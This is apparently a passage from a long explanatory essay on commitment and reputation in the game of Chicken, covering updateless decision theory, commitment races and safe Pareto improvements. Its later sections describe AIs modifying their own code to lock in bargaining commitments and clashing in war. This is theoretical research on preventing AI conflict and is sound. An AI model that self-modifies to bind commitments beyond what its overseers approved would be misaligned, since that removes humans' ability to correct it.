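A reputation for refusing does not deter a committed opponent. If a share p of opponents are committed, an agent known for refusing still loses 10p per encounter, so it takes longer to recover what it lost at the start. With z = 0.01, refusing is better than yielding only after 20(1 − p)/(1 − 10p) encounters, which is 38 encounters at p = 0.05 and 182 at p = 0.09. At p = 0.1 or above, refusing never becomes better than yielding, however long the series.

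Opponents with little to lose are also harder to convince. If a crash gives opponents −2 instead of −10, they dare unless they think the chance of a crash is at least 50%. Each crash may then only double z, so the agent could need six crashes and more than 60 encounters. Li and Pei (2021) find a similar effect in the chain-store game. A small subsidy for rivals who enter makes a store that is building a reputation fight more, but a large subsidy removes its incentive to fight.

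The calculation also assumes that the agent survives its crashes. Suppose each crash has a 50% chance of removing the agent from the game for good, and that being out is 1 point per encounter worse than yielding. A refuser that crashes twice is still playing with probability 1/4. If we count being out as 0, yielding is worth 1 and winning is worth 2, so over a long series the refuser averages about 0.5 per encounter and the yielder gets 1. More encounters don't help the refuser, because it will probably be out of the game and unable to play them. To come out ahead, it would need to survive each crash with a probability above about 71%.

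*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) shows that the risk of permanent exit can make a reputation worthless even to a very patient player whose actions everyone can see. Reputation keeps its value when the player is likely enough to stay in the game for toughness to be worth keeping up, and when opponents who hold the same belief about the player's type act the same way. In Luo's version of the chain-store game, the risk of exit comes from accommodating, because a rival who enters may drive the store out. An agent should therefore consider whether yielding could also end the series of games.

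Another assumption is that each opponent plays only once. A patient opponent who meets the same agent repeatedly might see it dare every time and still not give way, for fear that the agent will treat it even worse if it does. Wolitzky's lecture describes an exception when the tough action already holds the opponent to the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. Daring in Chicken does this, because the opponent can always get at least −1 by swerving and can get no more than −1 against an agent that dares. The opponent therefore has nothing worse to fear, and an agent that is much more patient than its opponent can still build a reputation. If both are equally patient and both want to be known for daring, neither is guaranteed to build one.

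Reputations can also erode when others observe behaviour imperfectly. A player with a long record can occasionally break its own rule and have the lapse mistaken for noise, until there are too many lapses for noise to explain. According to the lecture, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that this eventually happens to every reputation for behaviour that isn't an equilibrium of a single encounter. Their theorem doesn't cover a reputation for daring, because the outcome in which the agent dares and the opponent swerves is an equilibrium of Chicken, so the agent would gain nothing by swerving when the opponent already does.

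An agent might prefer a reputation for yielding just under 90% of the time, which would be worth −1.9p per encounter instead of −10p. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to random strategies in 1992, but such a reputation takes far longer to establish. If the agent yields to 89% of dares, an observer typically needs to see about 1,000 of them before the evidence favours 89% over 91% by ten to one. Distinguishing 80% from 95% equally well takes only about 16 dares. An agent that relies on its record, instead of on opponents who can predict it, may therefore have to yield much less often than the 90% limit allows.

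The same reasoning applies to an opponent with a reputation to protect. If it expects to meet 30 more agents who will all look at its record, it would dare even against a known refuser, because it would lose 9 points in the crash but could lose up to 30 by yielding. Its record would be useless if agents stopped yielding to opponents with a record of daring, so it belongs with the blind committers.

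### Opponents who imitate committed ones

Imitation can happen even in a single encounter if an opponent who has dared can still back down.

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models two countries in a dispute. Strategic leaders respond rationally to what they expect. If both leaders know that they are both strategic, and each knows that the other knows it, peace is the only equilibrium outcome. War becomes possible once a leader might be facing a "crazy" type who always takes the more aggressive option.

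In their introductory example, country A either attacks or keeps the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender, for a payoff of 1, or retaliate. If A is strategic, it answers retaliation by agreeing to an armistice, which gives B a payoff of w, between 1 and 3. If A is crazy, it answers with total war, which gives B 0. B should therefore retaliate only if it thinks A is strategic with probability above 1/w.

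In equilibrium, a strategic A can't always keep the peace. If it did, B would take any attack as proof that A was crazy and surrender, so a strategic A would want to attack. When crazy types are rare, a strategic A can't always attack either, because B would retaliate every time. So it attacks just often enough to make B indifferent between surrendering and retaliating.

If w is 1.1 and A is crazy with probability 1%, a strategic A attacks about 10% of the time and B retaliates against about 91% of attacks. The probability of war is about 10%, ten times the probability that A is crazy. Both leaders are strategic in about nine out of ten of these wars.

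The payoffs in Chicken produce a similar result. Suppose the opponent dares, the agent yields or holds course, and an uncommitted opponent can then still swerve at the last moment. Swerving this late gives the opponent −2, instead of the −1 for swerving straight away, because backing down after a dare is more humiliating. The agent's payoffs are unchanged, so it should still hold course only if the probability that a daring opponent is committed is below 1/10.

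With p = 0.01, 10 of every 1,000 opponents are committed. In equilibrium, 90 others imitate them and the other 900 swerve at once, so one in ten of the opponents who dare is committed. The agent yields to half of the dares, so a bluff averages −1, the same as swerving at once. The agent crashes into 5 opponents in 1,000 and averages −0.1 per encounter.

When the proportion p of opponents who are committed is below 1/10, there are nine imitators for every committed opponent. Opponents therefore dare with frequency 10p, and an agent who sees a dare should assign probability 1/10 to the opponent being committed, whatever the value of p.

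The agent could do better with a policy that opponents can see in advance. If opponents knew that it yielded to slightly less than half of all dares, none of the 90 imitators would bluff. The agent would then average −5.5 against the 10 committed opponents and 0 against the rest, or about −0.055 overall. This nearly halves its losses, although it treats each dare almost as before.

When p is above 1/10, every uncommitted opponent dares and the agent always yields, so imitators gain from the possibility that they are committed. Below 1/10, they do no better by bluffing than by swerving. Acharya and Grillo find the same pattern in their full model, in which either side may be crazy. When crazy types are rare on both sides, pretending to be one doesn't raise a country's average payoff. It does once the country is likely enough to be crazy, unless its adversary is also likely to be, in which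 case a strategic leader keeps the peace.

They explain the behaviour of strategic leaders by two opposing motives. The *reputation motive* limits how often a leader can pretend to be crazy. Leaders who seem less likely to be crazy must pretend less often to remain believable. The *defence motive* is to discourage the adversary from pretending. Leaders who seem less likely to be crazy get less protection from the adversary's fear that they are, so they must concede less often. A fall in the probability that a leader is crazy can therefore make that leader either more or less aggressive.

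Governments have tried this kind of imitation. According to his chief of staff, President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he ordered 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly towards the Soviet Union. Acharya and Grillo cite the historian Jeffrey Kimball, who thinks the strategy has worked for some leaders but not for Nixon in Vietnam. One case can't test the model, because it predicts that bluffs will sometimes fail and that, when crazy leaders are rare, bluffing won't benefit a leader on average.

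### Waiting to see who gives way

In many disputes, both sides can hold out rather than choose between yielding and crashing at a single moment, but each loses something as time passes. This is called a war of attrition, and it is central to Abreu and Gul's model.

Two players, i and j, demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ of a surplus worth 1, and these add up to more than 1. Either can concede at any time and take what the other leaves. Player i is committed, and so never concedes, with probability zᵢ, and player j with probability zⱼ. An uncommitted player pretends to be committed until it concedes. Revealing that it is uncommitted in any other way would be no better, because a player known to be uncommitted does best to concede at once if its opponent might be committed.

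Player i would get 1 − αⱼ by conceding now. If it waits a short time dt, this amount shrinks by rᵢ(1 − αⱼ)dt, where rᵢ measures its impatience. But j may concede in the meantime, in which case i gets αᵢ, a gain of αᵢ + αⱼ − 1. If λⱼ is the rate at which j concedes, the expected gain is λⱼ(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1)dt. Player i is willing both to wait and to concede only if the loss and the gain are equal, which requires

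λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

Each player's rate of concession is therefore set by the *other* player's impatience.

As time passes without a concession, each player looks more likely to be committed. If player j doesn't concede at the very start, the probability that it is still holding out at time t is e^(−λⱼt), so the probability that it is committed has risen to zⱼ/e^(−λⱼt). This reaches 1 at

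Tⱼ = −ln(zⱼ)/λⱼ.

In equilibrium, both reputations must be complete at the same moment. If j's were complete first, i would know it could never win and would concede immediately. Just before that moment, j would stop conceding and wait to win, so it wouldn't be conceding at the required rate. The player with the larger T must therefore sometimes concede at the very start, so that when it doesn't, its reputation jumps by enough to catch up.

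Suppose both players demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of r = 0.1 per day, so a payoff loses about a tenth of its value each day. Ann is committed with probability 0.1 and Bob with probability 0.01. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per day. If Ann holds out for ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 days, Bob becomes certain that she is committed. Bob would need about 23 days to convince Ann in the same way. For both to reach certainty at the same time, the probability that Bob is committed must jump from 0.01 to 0.1 if he doesn't concede at the start. He therefore concedes at once with probability 0.9.

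An uncommitted Ann expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and an uncommitted Bob expects 0.4. Because they concede at equal rates, only the ratio of their probabilities of being committed matters. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, Bob would still concede at once 90% of the time. An agent therefore needs to know which side seems more likely to be committed, and how many times more likely, but it doesn't need an accurate value of p.

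Ann can easily lose her advantage. If she demands 0.8 instead of 0.6, Bob loses less by waiting and stands to gain more, so Ann has to concede more slowly and takes longer to convince him that she is committed. Each player would then need about 46 days to convince the other. Bob would have no reason to concede at the start, so Ann's tenfold lead in reputation would gain her nothing and she would expect only 0.4. The same happens if she still demands 0.6 but is twice as impatient as Bob.

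If each player is committed with probability 0.1, neither concedes at the start and an uncommitted player expects a payoff of 0.4. An immediate even split would give each player 0.5, so a fifth of the surplus is lost to delay. The players never agree only if both are committed, which has a probability of 1%. In laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model, subjects imitated stubborn bargainers, as the theory predicts.

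Abreu and Gul also show that the delay disappears as the probability of commitment on both sides approaches zero. If there are stubborn types with a wide range of demands, each player's share is inversely proportional to its impatience. But this depends on the players knowing what agreement is worth to each other. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who doesn't know whether a seller's production cost is high or low. If the two possible costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough, the buyer offers a price between them. A low-cost seller can accept, but a high-cost seller holds out because it would lose money. Costly delay then remains even when the probability of commitment is close to zero. An agent that doesn't know how much its opponent would lose by yielding faces a similar problem, since the opponent may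 hold out because the terms would leave it worse off.

### When waiting risks a crash

Delay reduces payoffs gradually, and either side can stop the loss by conceding. Even if Ann and Bob never agree, each gets 0, only 0.4 less than they would have got by conceding at the start. A crash in Chicken is sudden and irreversible, and leaves a player 9 points worse off than yielding.

The same method works for a slow game of Chicken in which each second of holding out has a small probability h of ending in a crash. The risk of a crash takes the place of impatience. By waiting, the agent gains 1 point if the opponent gives way and loses 9 if they crash, so it is indifferent between waiting and yielding when the opponent gives way at a rate of λ = 9h. If h is 1% per second, each uncommitted player gives way at a rate of about 9% per second. If neither player could be committed, about one contest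 in 19 would end in a crash.

If the commitment probabilities are the same as Ann and Bob's, the player less likely to be committed again gives way at once with probability 0.9. But if both players are committed, they hold out until they crash, whereas two committed bargainers only fail to agree.

*Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* concludes that a hawkish tone can be an advantage only if the players can end the dispute with a costly war or strike.

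An agent can also learn about its opponent by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the opponent is more than nine times as likely to yield in the next second as the two are to crash. Suppose the probability p that the opponent is committed is 0.3, responsive opponents yield at a rate of 20% per second, and the chance h of a crash is 1% per second. At first, the chance that the opponent yields is about 14% per second, well above the 9% needed. The longer the opponent holds out, the more likely it seems to be committed, and after about 5 seconds the chance has fallen to 9%. The agent should then yield. Waiting this long gives an average payoff of about −0.89, slightly better than the −1 from yielding at once.

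Waiting before yielding works only if opponents don't know how long the agent will wait. A responsive opponent who could predict that the agent would give up after 5 seconds would wait for 6, and the agent would have risked a crash for nothing. Waiting helps an agent identify opponents who give way for their own reasons, such as fear or impatience. It doesn't help against perfect predictors unless the agent is also prepared to refuse to yield.

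### Concessions that set a precedent

When two players bargain repeatedly, one agreement may also shape the next. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new surplus in every round. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, that round's surplus is lost. If both are flexible, they repeat the last division they achieved, so a player who gives way also weakens its position in later rounds.

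When past divisions have no effect on later ones, players never commit to demanding less than the whole surplus. If past divisions do affect later ones, however, Pei finds equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every round.

These equilibria depend on some randomness. If both players were certain to demand half, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible. But if one were likely to stay flexible, the other would demand the whole surplus, since success would also set a valuable precedent. Each player therefore occasionally stays flexible and occasionally demands everything. Players are less inclined to stay flexible when the other might demand everything, and less inclined to demand everything themselves when that might cause a clash.

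Two players who are each committed to a fair share don't have to collide. In Chicken, they would commit to taking turns or tossing a coin, and refuse only an opponent who wants to win every time. Pei's result shows that players can sustain such an arrangement, but not that they will find it. The same game also allows worse outcomes, in which one player takes everything once and both then demand the whole surplus in nearly every later round.

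## Commitments made before the agent knows enough

The thresholds so far assume that the agent knew which types of opponent exist before it chose its policy. An agent that commits early to gain an advantage may not have had time to find out, and may have overlooked a type. Or both players may have committed before either could see what the other had done.

### An opponent the agent had never thought of

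In the full version of the model by Macé and colleagues, Alice starts by believing every opponent is responsive, so she plans to dare whatever happens, and then she sees her opponent dare.

On Alice's view of the game, this couldn't happen. Macé and colleagues assume that she now thinks of committed opponents for the first time, though they note that she might instead suspect that her senses had deceived her. She can't use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a daring opponent is committed, because that requires a prior p, which she never had. She has undergone awareness growth, so she needs a new prior over a longer list of possibilities.

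A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores what it has just thought of and carries on with its plan. Alice would dare no matter how common she now believes committed opponents are. This approach gives no answer if the agent discovers a rule that makes its planned action impossible. The agent then has to find a substitute, such as the closest plan it can still follow.

An agent with *ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness* asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under that prior from those consistent with its past actions. It is still updateless because it treats the dare as a reminder that committed opponents exist, not as evidence that it is facing one. Alice still dares if she decides that p should have been 0.05, but she swerves if she decides that it should have been 0.3.

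An agent with *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness* revises its policy in the same way unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

Macé and colleagues define "exploitable" here more narrowly than in ordinary use. An agent's way of choosing policies is *awareness growth-exploitable* if, in some decision problem, for some priors and some type of adversary,

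1. that type's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and
2. against that type alone, the policies the agent now considers best have a strictly lower expected payoff than those it considered best before. (The agent calculates both payoffs with its new awareness.)

Suppose Alice would respond to a dare by settling on p = 0.3 and swerving. Both conditions then hold for a responsive opponent. Its best policy is to dare, and the dare makes her think of committed opponents. Against it, she gets −1 with her new policy and would have got 0 with her old one.

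When the new prior is above 1/10, no policy can be both optimal and unexploitable, because swerving after a dare has the higher expected payoff but gives responsive opponents a reason to dare. Below 1/10, daring is both optimal and unexploitable, and all three kinds of agent behave alike. The table shows what each agent does after a dare and its expected payoff under the new prior.

| Alice's new prior (p) | Closed-minded | Ex ante optimal | Unexploitable |
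|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Dares: −0.5 | Dares: −0.5 | Dares: −0.5 |
| 0.3 | Dares: −3 | Swerves: −1 | Dares: −3 |
| 0.9 | Dares: −9 | Swerves: −1 | Dares: −9 |

Here Macé and colleagues compare only policies that always dare or always swerve. If Alice can randomise and her opponents know her probability of swerving, the conflict doesn't begin until p is about 0.53, because below that value, swerving just under 90% of the time is both optimal and unexploitable.

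The unexploitable agent does as badly as the closed-minded one in this game, but the two can differ in other games. Suppose Alice had read about committed opponents the day before and settled on p = 0.3. She would then learn nothing new from her opponent's dare, so the definition wouldn't apply and an unexploitable Alice would swerve. If she first thinks of committed opponents when she sees the dare, and settles on the same prior, she dares and expects −3 instead of −1. Her beliefs and payoffs are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why it should matter this much where she got the idea. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and accept that opponents can sometimes exploit it.

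That version depends on the new prior, and the best-known rule for setting one doesn't determine it. Under this rule, "reverse Bayesianism", an agent whose awareness grows keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already recognised. If Alice had thought cautious responsive opponents were three times as common as bold ones, and she then gave committed opponents a probability of 0.2, the cautious ones would get 0.6 and the bold ones 0.2. But the rule doesn't directly limit the probability she gives to committed opponents, and whether she should swerve depends on that probability. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones.

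### Steering what the agent thinks of

In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo objected that opponents could exploit an agent that revises its prior. An opponent could deliberately do something strange that the agent had never considered. The agent would add this behaviour to its prior, perhaps with a substantial probability, and conclude that it should have planned to yield. Opponents who expected this would hurry to commit to strange strategies, and the commitment race would begin again. Kokotajlo accepted that a prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since it doesn't change when an opponent does something the agent had already considered, but he wanted to see how much of the problem that would solve.

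One author replied that opponents would have a reason to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know from the start. This is true of Alice if p really is 0.3, because learning that committed opponents exist raises her expected payoff from −3 to −1, even though responsive opponents also benefit.

The reply works only if Alice sets p by a method her opponent can't influence. Suppose p is really 0.02. If she works this out from what she knows about how opponents become committed, she will keep daring, and a responsive opponent who predicts this will swerve. If the dare surprises her into settling on 0.3, the trick has worked, because the opponent only has to get her above 1/10. The principle of indifference would take her well past that. It would give committed opponents a combined probability of 3/4 if her opponent got her to think of three varieties of them. An agent is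 easy to manipulate if its prior depends on how many possibilities someone has brought to its attention.

Opponents may also not tell Alice everything she would want to know. At p = 0.3, she would get about −0.57 if she knew about both committed opponents and randomising. If she knows only about committed opponents, she always yields and gets −1. A responsive opponent gains by making her aware of committed opponents but has no reason to tell her about randomising. She is still better off than when she knew about neither, so this case doesn't refute the author's reply.

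Macé and colleagues list three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. Reconsidering may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond differently to closed-minded agents. For example, opponents may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict. At p = 0.05, a refuser averages about −0.98 if responsive opponents predict it with 95% accuracy, and −0.5 if they predict it perfectly. An agent that was sure of its prior might make itself closed-minded to gain that difference. But if p turned out to be 0.3, it would lose at least 3 points per encounter on average and be unable to change its policy.

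### Why a fixed prior is a poor place to stop

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a broader argument against sticking to an early prior. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) In Demski's example, a reliable predictor called Omega flips a coin once. It lands tails, so Omega asks you for $100 every week, forever. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week you would have handed over the $100 after tails.

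Before the flip, agreeing to pay is clearly the better policy. The coin is never flipped again, so the calculation is the same every week and an updateless agent keeps paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world it has long known isn't real. Demski expects many readers who would happily pay the first time to have doubts by then.

The trouble gets worse if the prior includes strange possibilities. Demski imagines an agent that initially assigns a 50% chance to ending up in a world of lizards, who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. An updateless agent with this prior may turn down good deals on Earth for the sake of rewards from lizards that don't exist. Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they are in, but a broad prior is likely to contain worlds like the lizard world.

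One principle Demski considers is "eventual learning". At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by its prior after updating on everything it had observed by some earlier time f(t), where f(t) must increase without limit. The agent can be updateless about recent events, but it must eventually update on everything it observes. In Chicken, an agent that began with p = 0.02 could keep daring after its first few crashes but would stop before its thousandth. Demski uses the principle to show what can go wrong with a fixed prior and doesn't fully endorse it.

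This goes further than the proposal by Macé and colleagues, because the agent eventually responds to ordinary evidence as well as to new possibilities. An opponent could therefore try to train it to yield, but a long enough delay would make this unprofitable. Suppose the agent starts yielding to an opponent only after they have crashed five times. The opponent loses 9 points in each crash compared with swerving, or 45 in total, and then gains 1 point per encounter. It comes out ahead only if the two meet more than 45 times after the crashes.

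Demski also answers an imagined critic who says that an agent must trust its own prior, because an agent that departs from updatelessness has a reason to modify itself to be fully updateless. Demski replies that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some results on when several kinds of updateless agents would preserve their own properties, so this part of the reply is now weaker.

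The rest of Demski's reply doesn't depend on that proof. Suppose people want an AI to act on their prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous according to the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and use it, not to remain updateless about the question. Demski thinks the same reasoning applies to people themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. This seems right for Alice too. Her original prior left out committed opponents because she hadn't thought of them, and that isn't a reason to keep treating them as impossible.

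### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) explains why agents might commit before they have thought things through. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

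An agent is "first" here if it commits before it learns what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. It may learn this just by thinking about how the other reasons, so more thinking can weaken its position. The agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and each other before committing, but each gains individually by committing earlier, when it knows less.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other instead uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

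These two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose two agents are dividing 12 units of something, and one of them has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 8 to the agent that can use all 12 and 4 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, they demand 14 units between them, even though each thinks it is only asking for what is fair.

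Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but argued that AIs might be more prone to them than people, because an AI could commit itself by altering its own code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless after first learning about the idea, and was later glad that there had been no way to make the resolution binding.

### When two updateless agents meet

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness might prevent some foolish commitments. If an agent has committed to one impartial way of dividing things only because it never thought of another, it can reconsider. Kokotajlo's two AIs might avoid their war this way if neither had considered the other's way of dividing things.

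But two agents can also clash when neither has overlooked anything. Each avoids making its choice depend on the other's demand, so they are in effect playing simultaneous Chicken, and each has reason to dare if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Their priors may differ, and either agent may be wrong about the other.

Suppose mutual swerving gives each agent −0.5, and each believes that the other will dare only 2% of the time. Each expects 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2 from daring and 0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.51 from swerving. Both therefore dare and get −10, even though each chose correctly given its prior, because both priors were badly wrong.

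The result depends on how much the agents dislike mutual swerving. With a 2% chance that the other dares, daring is better only if ε is above about 0.18. If mutual swerving gave −0.1, each agent would expect about −0.12 from swerving, so both would swerve.

An agent can partly protect itself by considering that its opponent may have reasoned the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a probability c that the opponent has done the same calculation and decided to dare, and that otherwise the opponent dares 2% of the time. The total probability of a dare is then c + 0.02(1 − c), which exceeds the threshold of 1/19 once c is above about 3.3%, so even a small chance of meeting an agent like itself makes it swerve. However, an agent that expects others to take this precaution once again has a reason to dare.

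Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make the agents' priors more similar. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence about each other. Bargaining methods that work well against one population of opponents may work badly against another, so agents with different histories may have learned different methods.

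Soto describes the problem as a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. If an agent lets its move depend on the opponent's, it can avoid a crash, but the opponent may exploit this to win. If it ignores the opponent's move, it keeps its bargaining power but risks a crash. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn something without reacting to it. Soto agreed, but replied that agents with different priors will choose to react to different information. An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

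In the example, the agent averages −0.2 by daring without looking. Suppose it could instead see the opponent's move and give its best reply. If this didn't change how opponents behave, the agent would yield to the 2% who dare and average −0.02. But some of the other 98% might dare because they knew the agent would look. Looking is better only if fewer than about 18% of them would do so. If they all would, the agent would get −1 every time.

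Soto doubts that competition would settle how updateless an agent should be. Updateless agents resemble gamblers who stake everything on their prior, so updating agents might survive longer. But updating agents might lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them.

### Thinking first and looking later

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the idea that agents have to hurry. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argues that an agent that learns about others by simulating them can think for as long as it likes and then commit to a modest demand, provided it does so before it runs the simulation.

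Demands could still overlap, so the essay proposes a punishment that grows with the overlap. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x%, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x = 47.

They lose 6% of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2%. If both demanded 60% and applied the same rule, each would get only 20%, and with demands of about 67% nothing would be left. The rule therefore works well only if agents can predict each other's demands fairly accurately. It also requires being able to destroy the prize a little at a time, which two drivers heading for a crash can't do.

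The essay's author first gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that locked in a demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid crashes with these blind committers, and the exception couldn't have encouraged them because they didn't know about it. For the same reason, a single agent has to count blind committers with committed opponents. But if agents reason this way, locking in blindly becomes a winning strategy. The author now claims only that the scheme can prevent a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

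### Commitments with a delay

Another proposal, the Boomerang protocol, gives agents time to discover that their commitments clash. Agents would register commitments on a shared system that records when each one arrived, such as a blockchain or an international body. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker could withdraw it before then.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to daring one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. Without the protocol, they would crash. With it, each must submit a final decision on whether to withdraw before the minute is up, scrambled so that nobody can read it until the deadline has passed. Only Bob, who registered second, may make his decision depend on hers. He submits "withdraw if Alice doesn't", and she submits "don't withdraw", so his commitment is withdrawn.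 She gets 0 and he gets −1.

Bob has good reason to submit the conditional decision. If Alice keeps her commitment, he gets −1 instead of −10, and if she withdraws it, he still gets 0. An unconditional commitment to dare would be better for him only if it persuaded Alice to withdraw, which the scrambling is meant to prevent. To stop Bob from telling Alice his decision, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision before its deadline cancel the commitment.

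The protocol has several weaknesses. Agents would still race to register first. They could also commit outside the protocol, so it would have to be the easiest and most credible way to commit, which its proposer considers the hardest part. Bob might still dare in order to build a reputation, or he might hire a trusted intermediary to submit a decision he has announced publicly.

The protocol also hides only the decision, not the reasoning behind it. If Alice can predict that Bob will dare unconditionally, she has a reason to withdraw, which gives Bob a reason to be that sort of agent. The protocol would help most when agents clash because messages arrive late, and much less when opponents can read each other's policies.

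### Making a clash less harmful

A different approach leaves the agents' demands alone and reduces the harm when they clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, published a research agenda on this idea in April 2026. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. If s stands for the strategies the agents would have used and f for the change, then

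uᵢ(f(s)) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every agent i and every s under consideration,

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff.

In the Center's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until both have made one. Each could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but both may keep their commitments unconditional for fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more. With a safe Pareto improvement, they could both demand 60% but agree in advance to simulate the war that would follow and abide by the result. Unlike a bargaining solution, this doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

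In Chicken, two agents might agree that if both dare, they will stop just short of a crash and accept a penalty that leaves each with a payoff of −2. The agents who each expected the other to dare 2% of the time would then get −2 instead of −10.

But they must choose their moves as if a crash still gave −10. Suppose each believes that the other dares 10% of the time. With a real crash, daring gives −1 on average and swerving gives −0.55, so both swerve and get −0.5. If they count on the milder penalty of −2, daring gives only −0.2 on average, so both dare and get −2. The agreement would then have left both worse off. An agent that counts on a penalty of −2 will dare whenever it thinks the chance that the other dares is below 1/3, while with a penalty of −10 it will dare only if that chance is below 1/19.

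The Center therefore looks for conditions under which agents wouldn't demand more because of such an agreement. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether both conditions are necessary.

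Each side must also want to take part. An agent may worry that agreeing will make the other side bargain harder, or that the two sides will insist on different improvements and face a new bargaining problem. According to the Center, a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which agents avoid these problems and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In Chicken, each side would then get at least −1 when both dare. The result assumes that the agents commit independently, hold particular beliefs about those who decline to take part, and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different ones. The last assumption is demanding because the agents must verify behaviour that never happens.

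Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a *surrogate goal*. An agent designs its successor to care about something new that the agent itself doesn't care about, such as the colour of a wall. The successor gives in to threats to repaint the wall as readily as to threats against what the agent values. If the threat against the wall is slightly easier to carry out, the threatener has a reason to choose it. If the successor then refuses and the threatener repaints the wall, this doesn't harm the agent's original goals.

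Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. The Center worries mainly that AIs or their developers could rule out safe Pareto improvements without noticing. For instance, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. In its experience, these models reason poorly about the subject.

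An agent that expects to meet committed opponents could gain from such an agreement, but only against opponents who also join it. At p = 0.05, a refuser averages −0.5. If half of the committed opponents had agreed to a penalty of −1 in place of a crash, the refuser would average about −0.28. A blind committer might well agree, since it wants to win and a crash would hurt it too, but an opponent that wants the crash for its own sake would not.

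## Whether to refuse when most opponents are committed

In response to Kokotajlo's objection to exploitable agents, one of the people he was arguing with asked whether an agent should never swerve, even when it is almost certain that the opponent will dare no matter what. With the payoffs used here and p = 0.99, an agent that always yields does far better than one that always refuses, getting −1 rather than an average of −9.9. An agent that refuses just over one dare in ten averages about −1.88.

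Kokotajlo probably wouldn't go that far. In the discussion under his essay on commitment races, he says that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. But he accepts that some opponents may still harm such an agent without benefiting. If there are enough of them, refusing may not be worth it to an agent that cares only about consequences. Others are less willing to yield. Some hold that opponents dare only because agents give in, and some doubt that an agent should ever believe a figure like 0.99.

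### Opponents as falling rocks

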